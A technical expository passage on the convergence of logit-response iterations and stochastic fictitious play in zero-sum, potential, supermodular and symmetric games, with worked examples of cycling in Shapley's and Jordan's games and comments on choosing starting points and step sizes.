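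Nash gap ≤ (1 − α)^T W₁ + 2n²α/τ + 2τ ln n.

With 6 actions, if the Nash gap can be at most 0.1 and each term gets a third of that, the last term requires τ ≈ 0.0093, the middle term α ≈ 0.0000043, and the first term about 950,000 iterations.

With shrinking steps, the bounds have the same three parts. The last column shows how the number of iterations needed grows as the target gap ε shrinks, if τ is proportional to ε.

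| Step size | Error from the steps after T iterations | Order of the iteration count |
|---|---|---|
| constant α | 2n²α/τ | (1/ε²) ln(1/ε) |
| β/t, with β above 1 and at most 2 | 8n²β²/(τ(β − 1)T) | 1/ε² |
| β/(t + t₀)^η, with η and β below 1 | 4βn²/(τ(T + t₀)^η) | 1/ε^(2/η) |

With steps of β/t, the first step would be larger than 1 and could produce negative probabilities, so t should start at 2. The bound for steps of 1/t has an extra factor of ln T.

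In the last row, Polyak's exponent of 2/3 gives an iteration count of order 1/ε³, which is worse than the 1/ε² for steps of β/t, even though slowly shrinking steps were much faster in the end in the previous section. The difference comes from the early iterations. In the matching pennies example, the stability limit is about 2τ², and steps of t^(−2/3) need about (1/(2τ²))^1.5 iterations to fall below it. If τ is proportional to ε, this is also of order 1/ε³. The bound reflects this long unstable period at low noise, and the advantage of larger steps appears only later.

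Faizal and colleagues leave open whether their method can need fewer than order 1/ε² iterations. Other methods need only order 1/ε when the players know the payoff table. Matching pennies suggests that their method cannot do better with constant steps and noise this low. Each time a player starts to favour the other side of the coin, the strategy overshoots by up to α, which keeps the Nash gap near √α. A gap of ε therefore requires α of about ε², and with steps that small, the effect of the starting point takes at least order 1/ε² iterations to fade.

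### A tighter bound for many actions

The factor n² in the drift inequality comes from a general bound on how much an n × n matrix can stretch a vector, and it can be avoided. The absolute changes in a strategy's probabilities add up to at most 2α per iteration, so no expected payoff changes by more than 2α. The error from approximating G by a straight line is half the variance of these payoff changes, divided by τ, which is at most 2α²/τ for each player. The 2n² in the drift inequality can therefore be replaced by 4. For 6 actions, this alone reduces the 950,000 iterations to about 53,000.

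Steps of 2/(t + 1) do better still. Suppose that W_t exceeds 2τ ln n by at most 16/(τ(t + 1)). Putting this into the improved inequality gives the same statement for t + 1. The first step is 1, which replaces the starting strategies outright, so the starting point doesn't matter. After T iterations,

Nash gap ≤ 2τ ln n + 16/(τ(T + 2)).

Setting τ = ε/(4 ln n) makes each term at most ε/2 after about 128 ln n/ε² iterations. The iteration count now grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, n.

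| Actions per player | Iterations for a gap of 0.1, original constant-step bound | Iterations for a gap of 0.1, steps of 2/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41,000 | 8,900 |
| 6 | 950,000 | 23,000 |
| 100 | 680 million | 59,000 |

These bounds all apply to the Nash gap and don't measure how close the strategies are to the logit equilibrium, so they can be useless for predicting noisy behaviour. At τ = 1 with 6 actions, the term 2τ ln n is 3.58, but the Nash gap can never exceed 2 with these payoffs, so the bound holds whether or not the iteration has converged. V is the better measure here because it falls to zero at the logit equilibrium.

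### Sampled play with a finite number of rounds

Drawing actions at random need not be much slower if the target is a modest Nash gap. Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that a version of stochastic fictitious play finds a Nash gap of at most ε in an expected number of rounds of order ln n/ε². For payoffs between 0 and 1, they use runs of

T = ((2 + √(2 ln n))/ε)²

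rounds, each of which succeeds with probability at least one half. If a run fails, the program starts again. With 6 actions and ε = 0.1, a run takes about 1,500 rounds. The payoff range in the table above is twice as wide, so the equivalent target there is a gap of 0.2. For the gap of 0.1 in the table, a run would take about 6,100 rounds.

This version adds shocks of constant size to each action's total payoff over all past rounds. Relative to the average payoff, the shocks shrink in proportion to 1/t, so this version doesn't compute a logit equilibrium for a fixed τ. In the example with 1,500 rounds, the effective noise level falls from about 10 at the start to 0.007 at the end.

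The proof bounds each player's regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned in total against the same opposing actions. Drawing actions from the logit response to past payoff totals keeps regret small against any opponent. In a zero-sum game, the two players' regrets per round add up to the Nash gap of their average play, so that gap is also small.

Dziwoki and Horčík cite a lower bound by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren, according to which any algorithm that learns about the game only through exact best responses needs roughly √n iterations in the worst case. Random shocks avoid this limit because finding a perturbed best response requires the payoff of every action, not just the identity of the best one. Each round therefore takes more computation in games with very many actions. The advantage also applies only to the worst case, and in their experiments on random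 games the shocks did not speed up convergence.

### Learning only from realised payoffs

In the methods above, each player can work out what every action would earn. Faizal and colleagues analyse a version in which players see only their own payoffs and have to estimate what each action would earn.

After playing action i and receiving the payoff r, a player updates the estimate qᵢ of what that action earns by the rule

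qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(r − qᵢ)/xᵢ,

where γ is the step size for the estimates. The division by xᵢ is the correction for rare actions described earlier, known as importance weighting.

The estimates have to change faster than the strategies. Each estimate depends on payoffs from many earlier rounds, so it is out of date if the opponent's strategy has changed a lot since then. The proof therefore sets α, the step size for the strategies, to γ times a small factor proportional to τ³/n². With 6 actions and ε = 0.1, the strategies move about two billion times more slowly than the estimates, not counting further factors that the paper leaves unspecified.

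Rare actions cause a second difficulty. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the logit response can make one action exp(2/τ) times less likely than another. The proof uses a τ of about 0.0047 in this example, which gives a factor of around 10¹⁸⁷. Dividing by such small probabilities would make the variance of the estimates enormous.

Earlier results had this problem. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* proves a bound of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors and a "smoothing bias", which is the Nash gap due to the noise. To remove the bias, players have to lower τ in proportion to ε, which makes the constants in the bound grow exponentially in 1/ε. This is partly because the proof uses V, whose curvature grows without limit as probabilities approach zero. If the goal is the logit equilibrium at a fixed τ, the dependence on ε is still good,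 but the constants can be very large even at moderate noise.

Faizal and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by using W instead of V and starting from uniform play. Each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old strategy, so after T rounds every action still has a probability of at least (1 − α)^T/n. The starting point's influence on the Nash gap shrinks at almost the same rate. When this influence has fallen to about ε, the smallest probability is still roughly ε/n, up to constant factors and a slightly higher power of ε, so it stays far above 10⁻¹⁸⁷.

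The expected Nash gap is at most ε after a number of rounds of order (1/ε)^(8+ν), up to a logarithmic factor for constant steps. Any positive ν works, but the constants grow as ν approaches zero. This bound is also proportional to n¹⁰. For n = 6 actions and ε = 0.1, n¹⁰/ε⁸ is about 6 × 10¹⁵, before the constants. The bound covers the worst case, so actual runs may be much shorter, but it is far too large to help decide when to stop. The guarantee also applies only up to about the round at which the gap is due to reach ε, because the probabilities of rare actions may keep falling after that.

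## Potential, supermodular and other games with guarantees

Theorem 6.1 of Hofbauer and Sandholm covers three kinds of game besides two-player zero-sum games: potential games, supermodular games, and symmetric games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy. Potential and supermodular games can have any number of players, but they can also have several logit equilibria. When they do, the user can't tell from a proof of convergence which equilibrium a run will reach.

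### Potential games

The simplest potential games give all players the same payoff, like the coordination game with payoffs of +1 and −1. Players' payoffs may also differ by amounts that depend only on what the others do, because such amounts don't affect anyone's choice. Suppose two people would rather spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers opera and player 2 prefers football:

| | Player 2: Opera | Player 2: Football |
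|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the players instead receive a common payoff of 1.5 if they go to the same event, 0.5 if each goes alone to their own favourite, and −0.5 if each goes alone to the other's. This common payoff is the game's potential, because each player's gain from switching events is the same as under the original payoffs. The logit responses are therefore also the same.

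A program can test for a potential by taking two players at a time and two actions for each. It goes round the four combinations, changing one player's action at each step, and adds up the gains of the players who change. A potential exists exactly when every such sum is zero. Here, starting with both players at the opera, the gains are −2, +2, −1 and +1, which sum to zero.

Let P(x) be the expected potential when the players use the strategies in x. The Lyapunov function adds the entropies:

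Π(x) = P(x) + τ Σᵢ H(xᵢ).

It rises along the logit dynamic for the following reason.

1. Let uᵢ be player i's expected payoffs and bᵢ the logit response to them. Since xᵢ moves at the rate bᵢ − xᵢ, it changes P at the rate uᵢ·(bᵢ − xᵢ) and the entropy term at the rate −τ ln xᵢ·(bᵢ − xᵢ).
2. By the logit formula, uᵢ equals τ ln bᵢ plus a constant. The constant drops out, because the entries of bᵢ − xᵢ sum to zero.
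3. Player i therefore contributes τ Σₐ (ln bᵢₐ − ln xᵢₐ)(bᵢₐ − xᵢₐ), summed over the player's actions a. The two factors always have the same sign, so the contribution is positive unless xᵢ is already the logit response.

The Lyapunov function for zero-sum games was convex, which ruled out a second equilibrium, but Π can have several peaks. In the coordination game, with x and y again the players' leans towards the first action, P is xy. Near uniform play, Π changes by about xy − τ(x² + y²)/2. This is (1 − τ)s² if both players lean by s in the same direction, and −(1 + τ)s² if they lean by s in opposite directions. For τ below 1, uniform play is a saddle, because Π rises in the first case and falls in the second. At τ = 0.5, Π is 0.69 at uniform play and 1.02 at each of the two coordinated equilibria.

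Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that when players draw their actions, the frequencies approach a connected set of logit equilibria with probability one. The proof needs more than the Lyapunov function Π, because if the values of Π at the rest points filled a whole interval, small random jumps could carry the process down through them, and it could climb back up and repeat the cycle. By Sard's theorem, these values have total length zero if the function is sufficiently smooth, and the entropy term is smooth enough. Any descent would then have to cross levels at which Π is rising everywhere, which small jumps cannot do.

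A stronger conclusion holds if every equilibrium is hyperbolic, meaning that the linearized dynamic has no eigenvalue with zero real part. The process then converges to a single equilibrium, which is a local maximum of Π. In the coordination game, the eigenvalues at uniform play are −1 ± 1/τ, so the condition fails there only at τ = 1.

Sampling noise keeps the process away from saddles, by an argument that Pemantle sketches. After t rounds with steps of 1/t, the remaining noise is typically large enough to move the frequencies about 1/√t away from an unstable point. The outward movement then has a fair chance of overcoming any later noise that would push them back. Because this chance does not shrink to zero as t grows, the process cannot stay near the point forever. The argument depends on noise in every direction, which the logit response provides by giving every action a positive probability.

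Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004, *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*) prove that in two-player potential games, isolated mixed equilibria are unstable once the noise is low enough. Sampled play in these games therefore usually ends near a pure Nash equilibrium. *Game-theoretical control with continuous action sets* (2014) makes the stronger claim that any logit equilibrium at low noise approximates a local maximum of the potential. The coordination game's mixed equilibrium is an exception, because the players mismatch half the time.

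In potential games, the players can also avoid tuning a step size by updating in turn instead of simultaneously. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) points out that when one player changes strategy, Π changes by exactly as much as that player's expected payoff plus τ times entropy. The logit response maximises this quantity, so every update raises Π, even with α = 1.

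### Rescaled payoffs and two-by-two games

The payoff changes that preserve convergence in zero-sum games also preserve it here. Multiplying one player's payoffs by k changes the weight on that player's entropy in Π to τ/k, and payoff terms that depend only on a player's own action become part of P.

Hofbauer and Hopkins use such rescalings to sort nearly all games with two players and two actions each. For each player, they add the player's payoffs when both choose their first action and when both choose their second, then subtract the player's other two payoffs. If the two players' results have opposite signs, the game is a rescaled zero-sum game, and if they have the same sign, it is a rescaled potential game. The Heads-and-Tails game gives 10 for player 1 and −2 for player 2, so it is a rescaled zero-sum game. The opera game gives 3 for both players, so it is a rescaled potential game.

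If the result is zero for one player, that player's preference between the two actions doesn't depend on what the opponent does. That player's strategy converges to a fixed value, and the opponent's converges to the logit response to it. Stochastic fictitious play with logit responses therefore converges in every two-by-two game. With three or more actions per player, most games belong to neither class.

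### Supermodular games

In a supermodular game, each player's actions have an order, and moving to a higher action becomes more attractive when the others choose higher actions. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Suppose two players each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and each earns the product of the two efforts minus 0.8 times their own effort. Adding one unit of effort changes a player's payoff by the other player's effort minus 0.8, so higher effort becomes more attractive as the other player's effort rises.

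One mixed strategy is higher than another if, for every cut-off, it puts at least as much probability on the actions above that cut-off. When the opponents' strategies move up, a player's expected payoffs change by amounts that are larger for higher actions. The logit formula multiplies each action's weight by exp(change/τ), so each action gains probability relative to every action below it. The logit response therefore moves up too. Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove this for other distributions of payoff shocks.

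This gives a simple way to find the lowest and highest logit equilibria with the undamped iteration. To find the lowest, the run starts with everyone at their lowest action. The first response cannot be lower than that, so the second cannot be lower than the first, and the same holds for each later response. The sequence never falls and is bounded above, so it converges to a logit equilibrium. Every equilibrium is above the starting point, and the iteration preserves this order at every step, so the limit is the lowest equilibrium. Similarly, a run that starts with everyone at their highest action finds the highest equilibrium.

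If the two runs end at the same point, the game has only one logit equilibrium, and both the logit dynamic and stochastic fictitious play converge to it from any starting point. The table shows average effort in the effort game at τ = 0.5.

| Iteration | Starting from effort 0 | Starting from effort 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
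| Limit | 1.87 | 1.87 |

The equilibrium is unique, although the contraction argument applies to this game only when τ is above 1, even after centring the payoffs. At τ = 0.2, however, the two runs end at average efforts of 0.02 and almost 2, so there are at least two equilibria.

When there are several equilibria, Hofbauer and Sandholm show that the logit dynamic still converges from almost every starting point. The exceptions lie on surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space of strategies, and their example shows that such exceptions exist. Five or more players stand in a ring, and each earns 1 for choosing the same action as the next player and 0 otherwise. With p players and logit responses, the eigenvalues at uniform play are

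exp(2πik/p)/(2τ) − 1, for k = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

The eigenvalue for k = 0 describes all players leaning the same way, and it is positive when τ is below 0.5. Most runs therefore leave uniform play and end with everyone coordinated. The other eigenvalues describe patterns in which the players' leanings differ around the ring. For k = 1, the real part is positive if τ is below cos(2π/p)/2. This cosine is not positive with three or four players, so the example needs at least five. The threshold is 0.155 for five players and 0.25 for six.

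Below the threshold, starting points on the surface that separates the two coordinated outcomes can lead to a permanent cycle. With six players, it is easy to choose such a starting point by accident. An example is when three neighbours lean towards the first action and the other three lean equally strongly towards the second. Players opposite each other on the ring then lean equally strongly towards different actions. Every update preserves this symmetry, so the six can never all agree. At τ below 0.25, the pattern travels round the ring for ever, unless rounding errors break the symmetry.

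Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that sampling noise prevents this when the space of strategies has at most two dimensions, and conjectured that it does so in general. Benaïm and Faure (2010) proved the conjecture in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*, showing that noise drives the process off unstable surfaces, much as it does off unstable points. In strictly supermodular games, stochastic fictitious play with logit responses and steps of 1/t converges with probability one to an equilibrium that is not linearly unstable. The damped iteration has no noise, so the user has to avoid symmetrical starting points.

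### Symmetric games with an evolutionarily stable strategy

Biologists introduced evolutionarily stable strategies to describe populations whose members meet in pairs. Suppose two animals contest a resource worth 2, and each acts as a Hawk or a Dove. Two Hawks fight and average −2 each, two Doves share and get 1 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource. If a fraction x of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns on average 1 − 3x more than a Dove. Hawks therefore do better than Doves when x is below 1/3 and worse when it is above 1/3.

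In general, let A be the payoff matrix of a symmetric two-player game. A strategy x\* is evolutionarily stable if x\*·Ax > x·Ax for every other strategy x close to it, so x\* does better than x in a population that plays x. The strategy x\* is interior if it plays every action with positive probability. In the example, x\* plays Hawk with probability one-third.

In this setting, Hofbauer and Sandholm pool both players' past actions into one list of frequencies. They prove that if the game has an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, these frequencies converge with probability one to the only logit equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. The version used for computation stores one strategy x and moves it towards b, the logit response to x.

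The Lyapunov function is τ KL(x‖b), the one-strategy version of V from zero-sum games. Under the logit dynamic, it changes at the rate

(b − x)·A(b − x) − τ Σₐ (ln bₐ − ln xₐ)(bₐ − xₐ).

The sum is the same as in potential games and is never negative, so that term helps decrease the function. The first term is negative whenever the game has an interior evolutionarily stable strategy. In such a game, when probability moves between actions, the actions that gain probability become less profitable relative to those that lose it.

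The result depends on storing one strategy for both players. At τ = 0.2, the pooled version of the Hawk–Dove game converges to a Hawk probability of 0.369. With two separate strategies, the game is a rescaled potential game, and the same equilibrium is a saddle. If the players' starting strategies differ even slightly, one player ends up playing Hawk with probability 0.993 and the other almost always plays Dove. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that with separate strategies and sufficiently low noise, fully mixed equilibria are unstable in almost all symmetric games.

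### Why traffic assignment is easier

In logit traffic assignment, drivers who make the same trip also share one strategy, and a route becomes less attractive as more of them use it. Caroline Fisk showed that the resulting equilibrium minimizes a strictly convex function, and *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the derivation. Let hᵣ be the number of drivers on route r, f_l the number on road l, and t_l(f) the travel time on that road when f drivers use it. The function is

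Z(h) = Σ_l ∫₀^{f_l} t_l(s) ds + τ Σᵣ hᵣ ln hᵣ.

Let cᵣ be the total travel time on route r. Moving drivers from route r to another route q for the same trip changes Z at the rate

(c_q + τ ln h_q) − (cᵣ + τ ln hᵣ).

At the minimum this is zero for every such pair of routes, so hᵣ is proportional to exp(−cᵣ/τ), which is the logit formula. The first sum in Z is convex because travel times do not fall as traffic rises, and the second is strictly convex, so there is only one equilibrium.

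Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, explain why this is possible. In many games where players in a group affect one another's payoffs, switching to an action makes it relatively less attractive. When two players have separate strategies and each meets only the other, only games equivalent to zero-sum games have this property. Convexity also depends on treating drivers as a continuous flow. In the game Cominetti and colleagues studied, each driver has a separate strategy, and several equilibria can coexist at low noise.

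The step-size rule that Bagchi and Boyles proved for traffic relies on these properties. In any game, an iteration near an equilibrium multiplies each part of the error by 1 − α + ακ, where κ is an eigenvalue of the linearized logit response. In traffic, every relevant κ is real and never positive, but other games can have different eigenvalues:

| Game and equilibrium | κ | Effect of a small step α |
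|---|---|---|
| Traffic assignment | real, zero or negative | removes at least the fraction α of the error |
| Matching pennies | ±i/τ | rotates the error, and shrinks it only if α is below about 2τ² at low noise |
| Coordination game at τ = 0.9, coordinated equilibrium | ±0.80 | the slower part of the error shrinks by only 0.2α |
| Coordination game at τ below 1, mixed equilibrium | ±1/τ | part of the error grows at every step size |

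A schedule that works well on road networks may therefore be slow or unstable in other games, and no schedule can make the coordination game's mixed equilibrium stable. With enough noise, some other games become as well behaved as traffic games. For example, the coordination game's Π is strictly concave when τ is above 1. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) gives general tests for uniqueness, contraction and strict concavity when payoffs are linear in the strategies apart from a constant.

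### Which equilibrium a run finds

The coordination game at τ = 0.5 shows how much the result can depend on the starting point and the form of the update. In the table, positive numbers mean a player leans towards the first action.

| Starting leans | Update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | any | stays at uniform play, with zero residual |
| 0.001, 0.001 | α = 0.2 | both play the first action with probability 0.979 |
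| −0.001, −0.001 | α = 0.2 | both play the first action with probability 0.021 |
| 0.2, −0.2 | α = 0.2 | converges to uniform play |
| 0.2, −0.2 | α = 1, simultaneous | the players swap between 0.979 and 0.021 for ever |
| 0.2, −0.2 | α = 1, in turn, player 1 first | both play the first action with probability 0.021 |

In the second row, the lean grows by 20% per iteration at first. It takes about 25 iterations to reach 0.1 and about 60 to come within 0.01 of the equilibrium. The initial residual is 0.0005, so a program with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop immediately and return the unstable equilibrium.

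The fourth row shows that damping can also lead a run to an unstable equilibrium. When the leans are exactly opposite, each iteration keeps them opposite and shrinks them by about 60%. The fifth row shows the familiar cycle of undamped simultaneous play, and the sixth shows that moving in turn avoids it.

A user can reduce these risks by choosing the starting points deliberately:

- **Near uniform play:** add a small random amount to each probability and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The amount should be large enough to put the initial residual well above the tolerance.
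- **Pure strategies:** start from every combination of actions if the game is small enough. Two players with six actions each have 36 combinations. In larger games, use a random selection.
- **Random mixed strategies:** draw these in addition to the pure ones, since they rarely come close to a pure strategy. If every mixed strategy over six actions is equally likely, only about 6 draws in 100,000 give one action a probability above 0.9.
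- **Lowest and highest actions:** in a supermodular game, these two starting points are enough to show whether the equilibrium is unique.

If an equilibrium attracts 5% of random starting points, 59 runs have a 95% chance of finding it. Even very many runs will usually miss unstable equilibria, so the number found is only a lower bound on the total.

To check whether an equilibrium is stable, we can perturb every player's strategy slightly in a random direction and run the iteration again with small steps. If the equilibrium is stable, the iteration should return to it. Two runs have probably found the same equilibrium if their strategies differ by no more than the numerical error. Similar expected payoffs are not enough, because the two coordinated equilibria in the coordination game have identical payoffs but opposite strategies.

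If there are several equilibria, the user should report each one's strategies, expected payoffs and the number of runs that ended there, along with the noise level, the step sizes and the method for choosing starting points. Averaging the strategies across equilibria could be badly misleading. In the coordination game, the average of the two coordinated equilibria is uniform play, which is the unstable equilibrium. The share of runs that reach an equilibrium depends on how the user chose the starting points, so it isn't the probability that people would play it.

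## Games in which the iteration keeps cycling

In games outside the classes covered so far, the logit dynamic itself can cycle forever. Reducing the step size then only makes the iteration follow the cycle more accurately.

### Shapley's game

In Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game, player 1 wants to match player 2's action, and player 2 wants to play the action that follows player 1's in the cycle 1, 2, 3, 1.

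| | Player 2: 1 | Player 2: 2 | Player 2: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

At every noise level, uniform play is the only logit equilibrium. A logit response gives higher probability to actions with higher payoffs, so in equilibrium player 1's most likely action must also be player 2's most likely, and player 2's most likely action must be one ahead of player 1's. If action 1 is most likely for both players, then so is action 2, and by the same argument so is action 3, so all three must be equally likely.

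To see whether the iteration reaches this equilibrium, let d and e be small displacements of player 1's and player 2's strategies from uniform play. At uniform play, when payoffs change, the logit probability of each action changes by the difference between that action's payoff change and the average payoff change, divided by 3τ. Player 1's response is therefore displaced by e/(3τ), and player 2's by d/(3τ) with each entry moved one action ahead.

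Two undamped iterations therefore divide d by 9τ² and move its entries one action ahead. Moving the entries round a ring of three is a rotation by 120 degrees, so the eigenvalues κ of the linearized logit response satisfy

κ² = exp(±2πi/3)/(9τ²), which gives κ = (±1 ± i√3)/(6τ).

All four eigenvalues have absolute value 1/(3τ), and the largest real part is 1/(6τ). Undamped iteration is locally stable if the absolute value is below 1, which means τ > 1/3. The logit dynamic has eigenvalues κ − 1, so it is locally stable if the largest real part of κ is below 1, which means τ > 1/6.

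Between these thresholds the iteration needs damping. A step of size α multiplies each part of the error by 1 − α + ακ. Writing ρ for 1/(3τ), the square of the largest such factor for small steps is

1 − (2 − ρ)α + (1 − ρ + ρ²)α²,

and this is below 1 if α < (2 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + ρ²).

| τ | Largest real part of κ − 1 | Locally stable step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | all, including undamped iteration |
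| 0.25 | −0.33 | below 0.46 |
| 0.2 | −0.17 | below 0.16 |
| 0.17 | −0.02 | below 0.014 |
| 0.1 | +0.67 | none |

In the last row ρ is 3.33, and the squared factor is 1 + 1.33α + 8.78α². Both coefficients are positive, so the error grows at every step size. With α = 0.001, it doubles in about 1,000 iterations. In matching pennies, by contrast, the coefficient of α is −2 at every noise level, so the error always shrinks if the step is small enough.

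These thresholds apply only to small disturbances. At τ = 0.35, undamped iteration returns to uniform play after a small disturbance. But if both players start by playing action 1 with certainty, they settle into a six-step cycle in which each plays one action with probability 0.744, and that action keeps changing. Such cycles disappear only when τ exceeds about 0.364.

### A run that never settles

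The table below shows a run at τ = 0.1 with α = 0.2. Both players start slightly in favour of action 1. Each cell gives the probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3.

| Iteration | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.242, 0.544, 0.214 | 0.172, 0.356, 0.472 |
| 12 | 0.256, 0.178, 0.565 | 0.584, 0.108, 0.308 |
| 18 | 0.565, 0.271, 0.163 | 0.299, 0.613, 0.088 |
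| 24 | 0.161, 0.569, 0.270 | 0.085, 0.299, 0.616 |

From iteration 12 onwards, each row is close to the previous row with every probability shifted one action ahead. The strategies cycle about every 18 iterations, and each action's probability swings between roughly 0.08 and 0.68. At τ = 0.25, the iteration is stable with the same step size, and a small error shrinks by about 4% per iteration.

When player 2 favours action 1, player 1 moves towards it to match. Once action 1 is player 1's most likely action, player 2 moves to action 2, player 1 follows, and the cycle continues.

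The size of the cycle depends on the noise, and it is small just below τ = 1/6. A third-order expansion of the logit dynamic around uniform play shows that at τ = 0.16 the probabilities swing only between about 0.27 and 0.40. A user who saw only the last few strategies of such a run could easily think it had nearly converged.

### Why shrinking steps hide the cycle

With steps of 1/t, the first t iterations cover roughly ln t units of time in the logit dynamic. If one cycle takes S units of this time, the total number of iterations grows by a factor of exp(S) with each cycle, so each cycle takes exp(S) times as many iterations as the one before.

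We can calculate S exactly at both ends of the unstable range. Just below τ = 1/6, the imaginary part of κ is √3, so a cycle takes 2π/√3 ≈ 3.63 units, and each cycle is about 38 times as long as the last.

As τ approaches 0, the players' responses become exact best responses. The two players then take turns to switch to a new target action, at equal intervals of time. Let r be the factor by which the probability of an action that a player is moving away from shrinks over one interval. The pattern repeats only if

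r³ + r = 1,

which gives r ≈ 0.682. A full cycle has six intervals and takes 6 ln(1/r) ≈ 2.29 units. Each cycle is about 9.9 times as long as the last, so a cycle that starts at iteration 1,000 ends near iteration 9,900, and the next ends near iteration 98,000.

The residual in this low-noise cycle never falls below 0.59, because at every moment at least one player is far from the action they are moving towards. Late in the run, however, the strategies change very slowly. No probability changes by more than 0.01 between iterations 100,000 and 101,000, so a test based on the difference between successive strategies would falsely indicate convergence with any tolerance above 0.00001.

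The cycle is easier to see when the step sizes shrink more slowly. Around iteration 10,000, one cycle at low noise takes about 320 iterations with Nagurney and Zhang's steps, 1,100 with Polyak's, and 89,000 with steps of 1/t.

### Jordan's three-player game

Linearization shows that the equilibrium is unstable, but not how sampled play behaves in the long run. In *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) determined this long-run behavior for a three-player game that James Jordan had introduced in 1993. Each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 to match player 3, and player 3 to mismatch player 1. Each player earns 1 for succeeding and −1 for failing.

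Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the players' probabilities of the first action minus their probabilities of the second. As in matching pennies, the logit responses are

x₁′ = tanh(x₂/τ), x₂′ = tanh(x₃/τ), x₃′ = −tanh(x₁/τ).

Uniform play is again the only equilibrium. Near it, three undamped iterations multiply each player's lean by −1/τ³. The eigenvalues κ therefore satisfy κ³ = −1/τ³, which gives −1/τ and (1 ± i√3)/(2τ). The logit dynamic is unstable at uniform play when τ is below 1/2.

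Benaïm and Hirsch proved that stochastic fictitious play then converges to this equilibrium with probability zero. As in potential games, sampling noise drives play away from an unstable equilibrium. Their general theorem covers logit responses with any number of players and actions, so it also applies to Shapley's game. Since uniform play is the only equilibrium there, play converges with probability zero whenever τ is below 1/6.

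They also showed that in Jordan's game, if the distribution of the payoff shocks is analytic, as it is in the logit case, the dynamic has only finitely many periodic orbits, and the players' frequencies instead approach one of them with probability one. They proved this by relabelling player 2's actions to turn the game into a competitive system, in which raising one player's frequency of an action never raises another player's tendency to choose it. In three dimensions, the long-run behaviour of such a system lies on a surface, so it can include equilibria and closed loops but not chaos.

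Their convergence theorem for the same game requires enough noise that the density of the difference between a player's two payoff shocks stays below 1/2 wherever that difference is between −2 and 2. With logit noise, this density peaks at 1/(4τ), so sampled play converges with probability one whenever τ is above 1/2. Their non-convergence theorem shows that it converges with probability zero whenever τ is below 1/2, which leaves only τ = 1/2 unsettled. For other noise distributions there can be a gap between the two theorems' conditions, and Benaïm and Hirsch left open whether convergence and non-convergence can both have positive probability in that gap.

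The cycling persists after any small enough change to the payoffs or noise, because an eigenvalue still has positive real part. It can also occur over a wider range of τ when there are more players. If n players stand in a ring, where one tries to mismatch the next player and the rest try to match, the eigenvalues are the n-th roots of −1, each divided by τ, and the dynamic is unstable for τ below cos(π/n). This threshold is 0 for two players (matching pennies), 0.5 for three and 0.81 for five.

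### Shrinking steps do not guarantee convergence

Mahlau and colleagues attribute to Robbins and Monro the claim that the two basic step-size requirements guarantee convergence. These games are counterexamples. Steps of 1/t meet both requirements and are also square-summable, yet Benaïm and Hirsch proved non-convergence in Jordan's game for these steps. Further conditions on the step sizes alone cannot repair the claim, because the non-convergence comes from the dynamic that the iteration follows.

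Benaïm and Hirsch apply Robbins and Monro's theorem to a different class of games, certain coordination games with a single equilibrium. They first prove that every path of the dynamic leads to the equilibrium, then use the theorem to extend this result to sampled play.

Mahlau and colleagues also cite Shapley's 1964 paper, which showed that play can cycle, as their reason for shrinking the steps. But Shapley's players responded to the average of all past play, which already amounts to steps of 1/t, so play in his example cycles even though the steps shrink. Hofbauer and Sandholm, whose theorems Mahlau and colleagues rely on, warn in their introduction that stochastic fictitious play does not converge in all games, and cite Shapley's and Jordan's examples.

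The Albatross program computes equilibria for a rationality of up to 10. In Shapley's game with payoffs of 0 and 1, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a rationality of 6, so cycling can occur within the program's range. Convergence is guaranteed for potential games and two-player zero-sum games, which include the fully cooperative and zero-sum games in the Albatross tests. In the unrestricted random games, a small share of runs could have cycled without noticeably raising the average errors.

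A test on Shapley's game that starts from uniform play would also miss the problem, because uniform play is the equilibrium. A slight change to one payoff moves the equilibrium away from uniform play, and at τ = 0.1 the same program would then spiral away from the equilibrium.

### Which mixed equilibria are stable

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, give a condition for identifying other games, with any number of players, that behave like Shapley's and Jordan's. They study the damped iteration with a constant step and allow strictly convex costs other than negative entropy. The cost must become infinitely steep at the edge of the strategy set, so that players use every action.

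Their condition concerns the game Jacobian J. This matrix records how a small change in each player's strategy changes the payoffs of every other player's actions. Its diagonal blocks are zero, because a player's own strategy doesn't affect what their actions earn. Let H be the matrix whose diagonal blocks describe the curvature of the players' costs, with zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues that determine stability are then

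κ = (eigenvalue of H⁻¹J)/τ.

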